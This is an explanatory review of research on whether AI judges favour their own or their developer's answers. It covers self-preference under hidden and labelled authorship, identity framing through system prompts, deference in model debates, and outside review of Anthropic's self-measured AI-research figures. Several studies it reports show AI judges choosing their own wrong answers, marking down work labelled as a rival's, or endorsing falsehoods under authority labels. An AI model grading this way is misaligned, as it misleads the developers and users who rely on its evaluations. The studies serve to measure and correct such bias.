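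The correlation between researchers' allegiance and trial outcomes is weaker evidence about grading than the forensic experiment. Nobody randomly assigns researchers their loyalties, and some may be loyal to a therapy because it works. Allegiance can also affect a trial before anyone assesses a patient. *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy* lists poorly trained therapists and unpublished negative results among the ways allegiance might affect reported results. Any overall correlation combines these effects with biased assessment.

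The badly delivered comparison treatment does have a close parallel in AI, because a developer could test a rival's model with poor instructions or on a cheap setting. The rival's answers would then really be worse, and an impartial grader would be right to mark them down. Some psychotherapy trials avoid this problem by having supporters of each therapy plan and supervise their own side. Model comparisons could similarly let each developer configure its own model.

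### When a developer measures its own model

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research its model Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, running from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous). At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic rated 26% of the work at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% at AL3 or above.

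According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude judge rated how people used Claude, not whether its answers were true. Anthropic therefore supplied the records, the investigator and the judge, but this does not show whether AI judges favour models from their own developer.

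The boundary between AL3 and AL4 leaves room for judgement. None of the work reached AL5, so at least 64% must have been at AL3. If a different grader moved a tenth of that work up to AL4, the headline figure would rise from 26% to about 32%.

Anthropic's stake could push the figure up or down. A high number could impress investors, but it could also alarm regulators and the public, especially as the company's chief executive was calling for slower AI development.

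In May 2026, METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, which drew on a survey of staff (METR, 2026). Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. This may have been an honest mistake, but it shows how an ambiguous response can be recorded as a definite one. METR asked for a larger sample and more detailed response options, and said that it would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence presented there.

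In November, METR published a study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR put the speed-up since October 2025 at 1.9 times on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, while Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7. METR said the figures differed because it had included unreleased models, so they don't show how an insider and an outsider would judge the same data.

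Other figures from inside the company erred in both directions, at least by METR's assessment, so a general tendency for insiders to exaggerate would not explain them all. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and one person's speed is not the same as the company's overall speed. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report in August understated the acceleration.

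METR's study also had a selection problem, because Anthropic could remove confidential information. Infobae reports that it removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that METR had complete independence to reach its conclusions, but accepted that the redactions made its work harder to check.

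Outside reviewers can also have a stake in the developer. METR relies on donations and does not accept payment for its reviews, but KSL notes that AI companies give it free access to their models. A reviewer who needs that access might hesitate to offend the company that provides it, although nothing in these reports shows that METR did.

### Two ways of marking the same olympiad

Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported that its model scored 35 out of 42 on the problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Google DeepMind (2025) had the contest's coordinators mark its model's proofs by the criteria they used for students. OpenAI tested its model without entering the contest and arranged the marking itself. According to OpenAI's statement, which the blogger Simon Willison quotes, three former medallists marked each proof independently and settled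 the scores by unanimous agreement.

Having three people mark separately reduces the effect of one person's mistakes, but it does not remove a bias that all three share, and their final discussion can make them seem to agree more than they did at first. The identical totals don't show whether the two panels were equally strict, because the panels marked different proofs by different models. To compare their strictness, the coordinators would have to mark OpenAI's proofs as well, or the medallists would have to mark Google's.

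OpenAI also had practical reasons for its arrangement. TechRepublic's *Google DeepMind Achieves Gold-Level Math Olympiad Performance, Matching OpenAI* reports that, according to an OpenAI researcher, the organisers invited the company to a version of the contest that did not use natural language. OpenAI declined because it was concentrating on systems that do. Mathematical proofs also leave less room for generous marking than many other answers, since other mathematicians can check published proofs for errors.

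Publishing the proofs does not prevent selective reporting. A company that tests its own model privately can announce a good score and withhold a poor one, whether or not OpenAI would have done so. Formal entry prevents this only if the organisers publish every entrant's score.

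## Do AI judges favour answers labelled as their own or as a rival's?

AI judges tend to score a text higher when the prompt says they wrote it than when it says another model did. The pattern is less consistent when the prompt uses real model names, because a name also has a reputation, and some judges score texts higher under a rival's name than under their own. Most of the experiments used story ideas, blog posts, research proposals or opinions, so there is much less evidence on whether such labels change judgements about facts.

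### Labels that name no model

Researchers can test "own" and "rival" labels in the same way as labels such as "human" and "AI", by changing only the stated author of a fixed text. Real names complicate the test, because a Claude model that sees the label "Claude" may respond to what it learned about Claude in training as well as to the answer being labelled as its own. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* by labelling work only as the judge's own or another model's.

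They also removed differences in writing style by having models choose ingredients for a story without writing it, so a judge could not recognise its own prose. Ten language models from nine developers each received the same 200 one-sentence ingredients, such as an event or a character, and picked the 20 most useful for writing a single story. Each model did this 30 times, which gave 300 selections. A simple classifier could still identify the right model from a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

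The same ten models then scored the selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence, "dimensionality" (how much the ingredients depend on one another for their meaning) and "tellability" (whether they contain a point worth telling). In a blind experiment, each model scored all 300 unlabelled selections three times. Seven of the ten scored their own selections higher on average than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also scored Kimi's selections highly, so they may have deserved the high scores. Grok 4.3 and the smaller of two Qwen models scored their own selections clearly lower than other models' selections.

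Chae and colleagues therefore adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the severity of each judge. An advantage of 0.18 points remained for a judge's own selections, but it fell to almost zero when they excluded two judges that barely distinguished one selection from another. They conclude that self-preference disappears under these controls. However, when they kept all ten judges and allowed self-preference to differ between them, the estimate was again 0.18, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.44. It remains unclear whether self-preference disappears, because that range includes both zero and an effect as large as the one they later found for labels.

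The label test used 40 pairs of selections for each judge. Each pair contained one of the judge's own selections and one by another model. Without labels, the judge had scored the two almost equally (within 0.25 points on average and within 1 point on each of the four criteria). The judge then scored each selection separately, three times with a prompt that called it "your own selection" and three times with one that called it the work of "another language model", so half of the labels were false. The table gives the average scores.

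| Who made the selection | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The "own" label added 0.43 points, regardless of who had actually made the selection. The real author made a difference of only 0.02 points, as expected, because the researchers had chosen pairs that each judge liked equally. This confirms that the pairing worked, but it is not evidence that judges are indifferent to their own work.

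The label had the largest effect on dimensionality scores (0.57 points, about a third of their typical spread) and the smallest on coherence scores (0.29 points). Coherence is the criterion closest to a factual check, because it measures whether the ingredients contradict one another. Labels may therefore have less influence when a judge has something definite to look for, but four criteria are too few to establish this.

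### Raising their own scores or lowering others'

Roughly two-thirds of the 0.43-point gap came from judges marking down answers labelled as another model's. Chae and colleagues compared the labelled scores with the scores from the blind experiment. Averaged over the ten judges, the "another language model" label lowered scores by about 0.28 points and the "own" label raised them by about 0.15.

Every judge scored work labelled as its own above work labelled as another model's, by between 0.19 and 0.65 points. Six judges raised scores under their own label and lowered them under the other. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, added 0.30 points and took off 0.34. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised scores for work labelled as their own but did not reliably lower the rest. GPT-5.5 lowered scores for work labelled as another model's but did not reliably raise those for its "own". Llama 4 Maverick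 lowered scores under both labels, but more when the label named another model.

This division is less certain than the total because the researchers used the blind scores both to choose the pairs and as the baseline. An answer chosen because its blind score was high by luck would tend to score lower the next time, whatever its label. This affects both labels equally, so it doesn't change the 0.43, but it can make judges look harsher to others, or less generous to themselves, than they are.

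Some of the 0.28-point penalty may also be for AI authorship in general rather than for a rival's work. The label "another language model" identifies the work as AI-made as well as not the judge's own, while "your own selection" does not mention AI. AI judges have marked down writing labelled as AI-made in other experiments, including Haverals and Martin's test of literary style. A third label, such as "a person's selection", would help to separate the two effects.

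### The same labels on research proposals

Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with full-length text. The ten models wrote 90 research proposals, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which wasn't a judge, rewrote them all in a uniform style. The judges scored the rewritten proposals from 1 to 10 without labels. The researchers then formed 85 pairs with similar overall scores and added the labels.

The "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points, novelty by 0.24 and excitement by 0.21. The increase in overall scores is about 2% of the scale's range, compared with 7% for the story selections. Expected effectiveness rose by only 0.05, which could easily be due to chance, and feasibility fell by 0.12.

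Feasibility scores fell, so the label doesn't simply add a bonus to every score. Bold projects are often hard to carry out, so a judge that finds a proposal more novel may also find it less practical, though the study did not test this. The judges did not clearly favour work labelled as their own on feasibility or expected effectiveness, the two criteria that someone could eventually check by doing the research.

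Even these are forecasts, and nobody carried out the projects. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that nothing their judges graded had a verifiable answer, and that it is unclear whether the effect would appear in reasoning tasks that have one. They also did not check their story criteria against human ratings. The experiment therefore measures how much labels change scores, but not whether they make the scores less accurate.

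### Real names on blog posts

Developers who compare models usually know their names, and labelling answers with those names produces a different pattern of judgements. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote a post of about 200 words for each of ten titles. The three models then judged all 30 posts with no names, with the correct names, and with the names rearranged in two different ways. They voted for the best post under each title and rated every post from 0 to 10 for coherence, informativeness and conciseness.

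When the posts had no names on them, each model chose its own between 45% and 50% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if it had no preference and the posts were equally good. With the correct names shown, Claude's votes for its own posts rose from 47% to 60%, while Gemini's fell from 45% to 11%. When the same Gemini posts appeared under Claude's name, Gemini chose them 51% of the time.

Claude's votes also depended on which rival's name it saw. It chose its own posts 54% of the time when they carried ChatGPT's name, but only 18% of the time when they carried Gemini's. A simple preference for itself would not produce this pattern, because both names belong to rivals and Claude chose its own posts no less often under ChatGPT's name than under no name. Saraf and colleagues write that, in one of the rearranged conditions, judges consistently favoured posts they believed to be their own.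 This contradicts their figures, in which Gemini favoured posts labelled "Claude" and Claude favoured posts labelled "ChatGPT".

The size of the effect depended heavily on whether the judges voted or gave ratings. Names moved votes by up to 50 percentage points but ratings by no more than 12 points out of 100, or 1.2 on the original scale. A vote can magnify a small difference in ratings, as it may have done with the "human" and "AI" labels. If a judge would rate three posts 8.6, 8.5 and 8.4, a name that adds 0.3 points to the last post moves it to first place and gives it the whole vote.

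The numbers are also less certain than they look. The judges apparently voted many times, since the paper reports percentages such as 11.32%, but repeated votes on ten titles can't show whether the result would hold for other posts, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. The experiment also rearranged all three names at once. When Claude's posts were labelled "Gemini", ChatGPT's were labelled "Claude", so Claude's posts may have lost votes partly because a competitor had gained a name the judges preferred.

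When answers are labelled with a real model's name, it is hard to separate a judge's bias towards itself from the effect of the name's reputation. All three judges favoured posts labelled "Claude", which suggests that reputation played a role. But when Claude was the judge, it may have favoured them partly because the name was its own.

### Telling a model which model it is

One way to separate the two is to keep the names fixed and change which model the judge is told it is. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) came to this method by accident in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*. They gave models eight good words and eight bad words, such as "love" and "hate", and asked them to write one of two model names beside each. In the public chat versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, 87% to 98% of the pairings favoured the model's own name. When the researchers used GPT-4o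 through the API, the interface programmers use, the figure was 51% against Claude and 53% against Gemini, which is close to chance.

The likely reason is that chat products begin with a hidden instruction, called a system prompt, that identifies the model, while models used through an API may not receive one. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash both answered "Claude 2.0" when asked through the API which version of Claude they were.

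Lehr and colleagues then added one sentence to the system prompt stating which model was responding. When they told GPT-4o that it was ChatGPT, 94% of its pairings favoured GPT over Gemini. When they told it that it was Gemini, only 0.2% did. Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured Gemini over Claude in 90% of pairings when told its true identity and in 12% when told it was Claude. Against GPT, the false identity lowered the figure from 99% to 56%, removing most of the preference without reversing it. The effect also appeared with an invented model called Kingo, whose reputation the models could not have learned.

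GPT-4o also favoured the company behind whichever model it was told it was. It preferred OpenAI to Google in 98% of pairings when told it was ChatGPT, and in 10% when told it was Gemini. Reputation seems to have mattered more for chief executives. Even when told it was ChatGPT, GPT-4o paired more of the good words with Google's Sundar Pichai than with OpenAI's Sam Altman, whom it favoured in only 38% of pairings. When told it was Gemini, it favoured Altman in 9%.

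Pairing a name with "love" is very different from grading an answer, so the researchers also asked the models to rate job candidates who praised one model, security software built on one model, and the safety of a medical chatbot. In 20 of 24 comparisons, the models gave significantly higher ratings to the option that matched the identity in the system prompt.

The chatbot ratings, on a scale of 1 to 7, show how the design separates the two influences. When told it was ChatGPT, GPT-4o rated a chatbot built on GPT 0.15 points safer than one built on Gemini. When told it was Gemini, it rated the GPT chatbot 0.55 points less safe. Let *r* be the advantage of GPT's name over Gemini's regardless of the identity the judge is given, and let *s* be the advantage of the name that matches that identity. If the two effects add, *r* + *s* = 0.15 and *r* − *s* = −0.55, so *r* = −0.20 and *s* = 0.35. GPT-4o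 therefore slightly favoured Gemini's name, but the identity it was given had a larger effect.

Reputation can also influence a judge more than its assigned identity does. Gemini 2.0 Flash rated a chatbot built on Claude safer than one built on Gemini by 0.14 points when the judge was told it was Gemini, and by 0.38 when it was told it was Claude. The same calculation gives an advantage of 0.26 points for Claude's name and 0.12 for the assigned identity. A judge can thus favour its own identity and still give a rival the higher score. This may also explain why Gemini gave lower scores to blog posts under its own name.

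The calculation assumes that a model favours a false identity as strongly as its true one, which may be wrong. Some of the effect could also come from repeating a model's name in the system prompt and the task, rather than from the assigned identity. None of the main experiments tested this by naming a model in the system prompt without telling the judge that it was that model.

The models rated products rather than marking answers as true or false. But one of the four questions about the chatbot was how likely it was to give clinically inaccurate advice, and the description included a salesman's claim that the model inside it was more honest than its rival. The ratings therefore depend partly on whether the judge accepted that claim. This makes them more relevant to judgements of truth than the word pairings, even though the judge could not check the claim.

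Lehr and colleagues' findings also make the blog-post experiment harder to interpret, because Saraf and colleagues do not report telling each judge which model it was. If Gemini did not recognise the name "Gemini" as its own, its low votes for that name reflect only the brand's reputation. The phrase "your own selection" avoids this problem because it refers to the judge without naming the model.

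### When a name suggests an opinion

A name can also change what a judge expects the author to think. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) write 4,800 short statements on 24 topics, including vaccine mandates, media freedom and Taiwan's sovereignty. Each model then rated how far it agreed with every statement, from 0 to 1. It rated each statement ten times, once with no author named and nine times with a different author named each time, for a total of 192,000 ratings across the four models.

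Naming the judge as the author lowered its average agreement for every model except o3-mini, whose agreement rose slightly. This seems to conflict with Chae and colleagues' finding of higher scores for "own" work, but the two studies used different labels. Germani and Spitale's prompt named the author in the third person and added a country, as in "Deepseek Reasoner, a LLM from China", without telling the judge that this was its own name. Average agreement without names was also above 90%, which left little room for a favourable label to raise it.

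The country had a large effect on some topics. DeepSeek Reasoner rated its agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 50% when no author was named, but at 0% when the prompt attributed the statement to DeepSeek Reasoner. In its explanation, it wrote that the statement contradicted the One-China policy, under which Beijing claims Taiwan. In another case, its agreement fell from 85% to 0% when the author changed from "a person" to "a person from China". Across all topics, the Chinese label lowered its agreement by about 6 percentage points compared with no label.

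Germani and Spitale argue that the models were checking each statement against the view they expected from its author. If so, a judge may give a low rating because the statement is surprising from that author, not because it judged the statement false. Such a rating is a poor measure of truth, but this fault is different from a bias against the judge's own model or against a rival.

On some topics, a judge did favour statements labelled with its own name. Mistral's agreement with statements about the origin of COVID-19 averaged 98.3% when they were attributed to Mistral and between 94.5% and 94.8% when they were attributed to the other three models. Unlike most of the topics, the origin of the virus is a question of fact, but the researchers had no agreed answer to check the statements against, so the higher agreement could have made Mistral's judgements more or less accurate.

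### Labels on factual answers

A few experiments have used labels with questions that have known answers. They mostly measure which answer a model gives after seeing a label, not how it grades an answer, but they show whether labels can lead models towards or away from the truth.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then asked it to choose again, either showing it its first answer or replacing that answer with "xx". Many of these second prompts also contained advice from a fictitious second model. Gemma changed its answer 13% of the time when it could see its first choice and 33% of the time when it could not. When the researchers presented the first answer as another model's, Gemma changed its answer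 31% to 33% of the time, whether or not the first answer was visible. Seeing the answer again therefore did not by itself make Gemma more likely to keep it.

Labels had the opposite effect in debates between models. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) ran debates on questions about science, medicine, common sense and school mathematics. Each debate was between copies of one model, so a peer's answer was no more likely to be right than a participant's own. Before answering again, each participant saw its previous answer and a peer's, with labels showing which was which.

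When the two answers differed, the researchers subtracted the rate at which participants kept their own answer from the rate at which they adopted the peer's. They measured the labels' effect as the difference between this gap with labels and without them. On medical questions with labels, participants running on Qwen2.5-32B adopted the peer's answer 80% of the time and kept their own 19% of the time, a gap of 61 percentage points. Without labels, the figures were 51% and 49%, a gap of 2 points. Across five models and four sets of questions, the labels pushed participants towards the peer's answer in 18 of 20 combinations.

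This deference made some answers worse. Without the labels, participants in the same medical debates switched from a correct answer to a wrong one 64% less often, but from a wrong answer to a correct one only 15% less often.

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because participants in the debates always faced an answer that contradicted their own, and Kumaran and colleagues also found that models gave opposing advice too much weight. A model may hold on to an answer because it is labelled as its own and still give way when a peer disagrees. The experiments also used different models. Unlike the other models in the debates, Mistral 7B was more likely to keep its own answer on the mathematics questions when answers were labelled.

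Authority labels can also lead models to endorse falsehoods. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), models answered questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, after seeing answers from peers. A separate classifier estimated how strongly each new answer endorsed a false claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. When all the peers were wrong, adding authority labels to their answers raised the average estimate from 0.26 to 0.40. When at least some of the peers were right, the labels made almost no difference. Seeing a correct answer may therefore protect a model from a misleading label, but a judge grading a single answer often has nothing to compare it with.

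None of these three experiments had a judge mark the same factual answer as true or false under both its own name and a rival's, and the closest results point in different directions. Judges that scored work labelled as their own higher on novelty did not do so on feasibility, which suggests that the bias may weaken when judges have something to check. The debates show that labels can still override a correct answer, although the bias there favoured the other participant.

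## Do AI judges favour their own answers when the author is hidden?

Most AI judges rate their own answers more highly than other judges do, even when nothing in the prompt says who wrote them. Much of this preference has causes other than authorship. A strong model often prefers its own answer because that answer is right, and a judge that got a question wrong tends to accept other models' wrong answers too. After researchers allow for both, some judges still favour their own answers, but less strongly, including on factual questions and code.

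### Recognition and familiarity

Self-preference is an AI judge's tendency to score its own answers above those of other models. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 for it. Each judge saw two unlabelled summaries of a news article, one it had written and one by another model or a person, and chose the better one. The researchers could detect self-preference without knowing which summary was better. If two models agreed about quality, their average preferences for their own summaries over each other's would add up to 100%, but for each pair of models the total was higher.

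The models could also recognise their own summaries to some extent, and GPT-4 did so 73.5% of the time. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to do this better, the models' preference for their own summaries rose as their recognition improved. Panickssery and colleagues suspect that judges favour their own text because they recognise it, but acknowledge that the correlation doesn't prove this. The training also made the models more confident in their choices, which could have raised both their recognition and preference scores.

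Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that AI judges prefer familiar text. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model can easily predict the text. Their data came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two chatbots' answers. Of the six models whose perplexity they could calculate in the main experiment, four favoured predictable answers more strongly than people did. For those four, it made little difference whether the judge had written the answer itself. A judge may therefore favour its own answers because they are predictable to it, even if it doesn't recognise them.

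However, the researchers couldn't calculate perplexity for GPT-4, which had the largest self-preference of the eight models they tested. One of the four models that favoured predictable text also tended to underrate its own answers, so familiarity doesn't always lead to self-preference. In Chae and colleagues' blind test, where the judges had no prose style to use as a cue, no clear self-preference remained after they adjusted for quality.

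GPT-4's score may also overstate its bias. When people preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 agreed with them 94.5% of the time, but when they preferred the other answer, it agreed only 42.5% of the time. Wataoka and colleagues measure its bias as the difference, 52 percentage points. But people had preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these comparisons. The few comparisons it lost probably include many close calls and some careless votes, so an impartial judge would also have disagreed with people more often in them.

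Both studies measured which text the judges liked without checking whether it was true. In one example, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 gave the list, while GPT-4 first explained that it couldn't see the user's surroundings. People preferred the direct answer and GPT-4 preferred its own, but neither answer was false.

### When the judge's own answer is right

A stronger model may prefer its own answers simply because they are better, so researchers need tasks whose answers they can check to identify bias. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used 500 mathematics problems, 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the general-knowledge test MMLU, and a set of short programming tasks.

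Eleven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families each compared their own answers with those of seven other models, ranging from a very small Llama model to GPT-4o. They were not told which model wrote which answer, and they judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. The most informative pairs had exactly one correct answer. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer in such a pair, it was right 97% of the time on mathematics, 84% on general knowledge and 85% on code. Models that were better at a task tended to be better judges of it and to choose their own answers more often. The strongest models therefore favoured their own answers mostly when those answers were correct.

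The same judges did much worse when their own answer was wrong and the other was right. The table shows how often four of them chose their own answer in these cases, which is harmful self-preference.

| Judge | Mathematics | General knowledge | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86.2% | 73.5% | 62.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 34.3% | 73.4% | 44.1% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 63.6% | 46.9% | 39.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.7% | 30.1% | 44.4% |

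Stronger models tended to choose their own wrong answers over correct ones more often, especially on mathematics and general knowledge. But a strong model is rarely wrong on a question that a weak one gets right, so some of these percentages are based on very few cases. The 86.2% for Qwen2.5-72B is an average over seven opponents. The model chose its own wrong answer every time against five opponents, but only about half the time against the two strongest, GPT-4o and Mistral-Small.

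The judges also had to give their verdict as a single letter, without reasoning first. When Chen, Wei and colleagues let them reason, the rate of harmful choices on mathematics fell from 59.5% to 27.0% for Qwen2.5-14B and from 71.0% to 56.2% for Qwen2.5-32B. Some of the harmful choices therefore seem to have come from not checking the answers, which could lead a judge to accept another model's mistakes as well as its own.

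### An example with 100 comparisons

Suppose a judge compares its own answer with another model's on 100 questions, and exactly one answer in each pair is right. Its answer is right in 70 pairs, and it picks that answer in 66 of them. In the other 30, it picks its own wrong answer 15 times.

The judge picked its own answer 81 times and was right in 66 of them (81%), so most of its self-preference was legitimate. It wrongly picked its own answer in 15 of the 30 cases where it could have made that mistake, a harmful self-preference rate of 50%.

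That 50% doesn't show how many of the judge's 15 errors happened because the answer was its own. The judge had answered all 30 questions wrong, so they are probably hard, and a wrong answer to a hard question can look convincing to any judge. Suppose an unrelated judge of equal skill compares the same 30 pairs and makes the same wrong choice in 12 of them. Those 12 errors must have another cause, because this judge has no answer of its own to favour. Self-favour could then explain only 3 of the first judge's 15 errors, which is 10% of the 30 pairs instead of 50%.

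### Replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's

An unrelated judge of exactly equal skill is hard to find, so Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, used the same judge for both measurements. They first measured the probability that the judge would choose its own answer over a rival's better one. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that was also worse than the rival's, and measured the probability that the judge would choose the replacement. If the judge in the example chose its own wrong answer in 15 of the 30 pairs and the replacement in 12, the difference would again be 3.

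The researchers applied this control to repeats of four earlier studies, including those by Panickssery and colleagues and by Chen, Wei and colleagues. They report that it accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. The results they list for each judge and test average 89.6% only without four tests on news summaries. With those tests, the average is 93.5%.

The results also varied widely around the average. Some judges were less likely to choose a worse answer when it was their own than when it was another model's. In the average, these cases offset others in which a clear self-preference remained. About half of the results showed no statistically reliable self-preference after the control. The table gives examples from both groups.

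| Test | Standard for the better answer | Judge | Probability of choosing its own worse answer | Difference from another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Known answer | Qwen2.5-72B | 54% | +20 points |
| Mathematics | Known answer | Llama-3.3-70B | 21% | −4 points |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | Known answer | Llama-3.3-70B | 65% | +23 points |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | Known answer | Llama-3.2-3B | 19% | −13 points |
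| Code | Running the program | Qwen2.5-72B | 26% | +10 points |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | Vote of three AI judges on truthfulness | Gemma-2-9B | 29% | +12 points |
| General requests (AlpacaEval) | Vote of three AI judges on helpfulness | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 50% | 0 points |
| News summaries | GPT-5's choice | GPT-4 | 47% | −23 points |

The tests on mathematics, general knowledge and code concern whether answers are correct. On mathematics, only two of the 11 judges kept a reliable self-preference, and the result for Qwen2.5-72B comes from 20 cases. On general knowledge, seven did. All three judges tested on common misconceptions also kept a reliable self-preference, of between 9 and 12 points, but other AI judges decided which answers counted as truthful in that test.

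The news summaries were judged on quality, and Panickssery and colleagues used them when they first linked self-preference to recognition. With the control, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 points less likely to choose the worse summary when it was their own than when it was another model's. If GPT-5 identified the better summaries correctly, the original experiment may not have found a bias towards the judge's own text.

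Roytburg and colleagues attribute most of the measured self-preference to uncertainty on hard questions. Their evidence is that a judge's votes were similarly uncertain whether the worse answer was its own or another model's (a correlation of 0.85). This is weak evidence, because a judge that always gave its own answers the same small bonus could produce a similar correlation. The control also removes any other cause that affects other models' worse answers equally, such as a preference for a style that many models share. It therefore shows that most of the errors were not specific to the judge's own answers, but not that uncertainty caused them.

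The remaining 10% could come from the judge's false beliefs rather than favouritism. A judge that believes Sydney is the capital of Australia will answer "Sydney" and later mark "Sydney" as correct, whoever wrote it. If the replacement answer is "Melbourne", the judge will reject it, and the difference will look like self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues checked for this by using only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were similar but less precise, so false beliefs probably don't explain all of the 10%.

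*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) argues that hiding authorship can never completely remove self-preference, because a judge can still tell two answers apart when they express different opinions. To remove it completely, the judge's verdict would have to stop depending on what it believes is correct, which would defeat the purpose of asking it.

### Comparing a judge with a panel of other judges

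Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, measured self-preference against a "gold" standard, the combined verdict of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Their score is the share of comparisons that a model's answers won when the model itself was the judge, minus the share they won according to this panel. In the example with 100 comparisons, the judge would give its own answers 81 wins and a panel that was always right would give them 70, so the score would be 11 points.

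The main results in *Beyond the Surface* concern how helpful answers to general requests were, not whether they were correct. Qwen2.5-0.5B rated its own answers 41.7 points higher than the panel did, while the much larger Qwen2.5-14B rated its own only 2.1 points higher. The paper concludes that larger models are less biased, which seems to contradict Chen, Wei and colleagues' finding that stronger models had higher rates of harmful self-preference.

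The smallest models may have been guessing. Qwen2.5-0.5B's opponent was Llama-3.1-70B, a far stronger model that the panel preferred in most comparisons. A judge that chose at random would award itself half the wins and appear heavily biased. Roytburg and colleagues reused the study's published data and found results consistent with guessing, as Qwen2.5-0.5B chose its own worse answer about 50% of the time and another model's worse answer equally often.

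For larger models, the panel measure can hide a bias because opposite errors cancel. The judge in the example wrongly chose its own answer 15 times and wrongly rejected it 4 times, so its score was only 11. After Roytburg and colleagues' control, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B still favoured their own worse answers by 9 and 12 points on general requests. The larger models' overall scores near zero therefore don't mean they were impartial when their own answer was worse.

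*Beyond the Surface* also tested whether style mattered. After DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both models' answers in the same "attractive" style, the score for a version of Llama-3.1-8B without instruction training fell from 18.7 points to 7.2. This suggests that some of the preference was for the judge's own writing style. But the panel may also have rated the weaker model's answers higher after the rewriting, which would have reduced the gap even if the judge's own verdicts had stayed the same.

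The panel is a rough standard for individual answers. In 100 comparisons, the panel gave one model 66% of the wins and human raters gave the same model 63%, but the panel and the raters agreed on only 74 comparisons. Tasks that a computer can check are a safer way to identify which answers a judge got wrong.

### Marking answers against a checklist

The best evidence that a bias about correctness remains comes from *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026). Twelve models marked one another's answers and their own against a rubric, a checklist of criteria that an answer either meets or fails. They marked answers to two sets of tasks for which a computer could check every verdict: 541 prompts with simple instructions, such as to avoid commas, and 177 programming problems. For the programming problems, the judges had to say whether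 each program would pass each of its tests.

The researchers counted how often each judge marked a criterion as met when the answer had failed it. They then divided the judge's rate of such errors on its own answers by its average rate on answers from models in other families. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On the programming problems, eight of the 12 judges had a ratio reliably above 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 1.8, GPT-oss-120B's was 6.0 and GPT-5's was about 20. On the simple instructions, all the ratios were between about 1.0 and 1.5, and only two were reliably above 1.

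GPT-5 could have a ratio of 20 and still have rejected most of its own failures. Its verdicts on the programming tests were 97% correct, so it rarely accepted other models' failures, and even a low rate of accepting its own could be 20 times as high. The ratio would be 20 if it accepted 2% of its own failures and 0.1% of other models', or 20% and 1%.

GPT-5's mistakes may also have been harder to spot, since it was one of the best models at programming. To test this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how accurately the 12 judges had marked them and recalculated the ratio within each group. GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in the three groups that were hardest to judge, so difficulty explained only part of its self-preference. GPT-oss-120B's ratio fell to 1.1 in the hardest group, which does not show a reliable preference.

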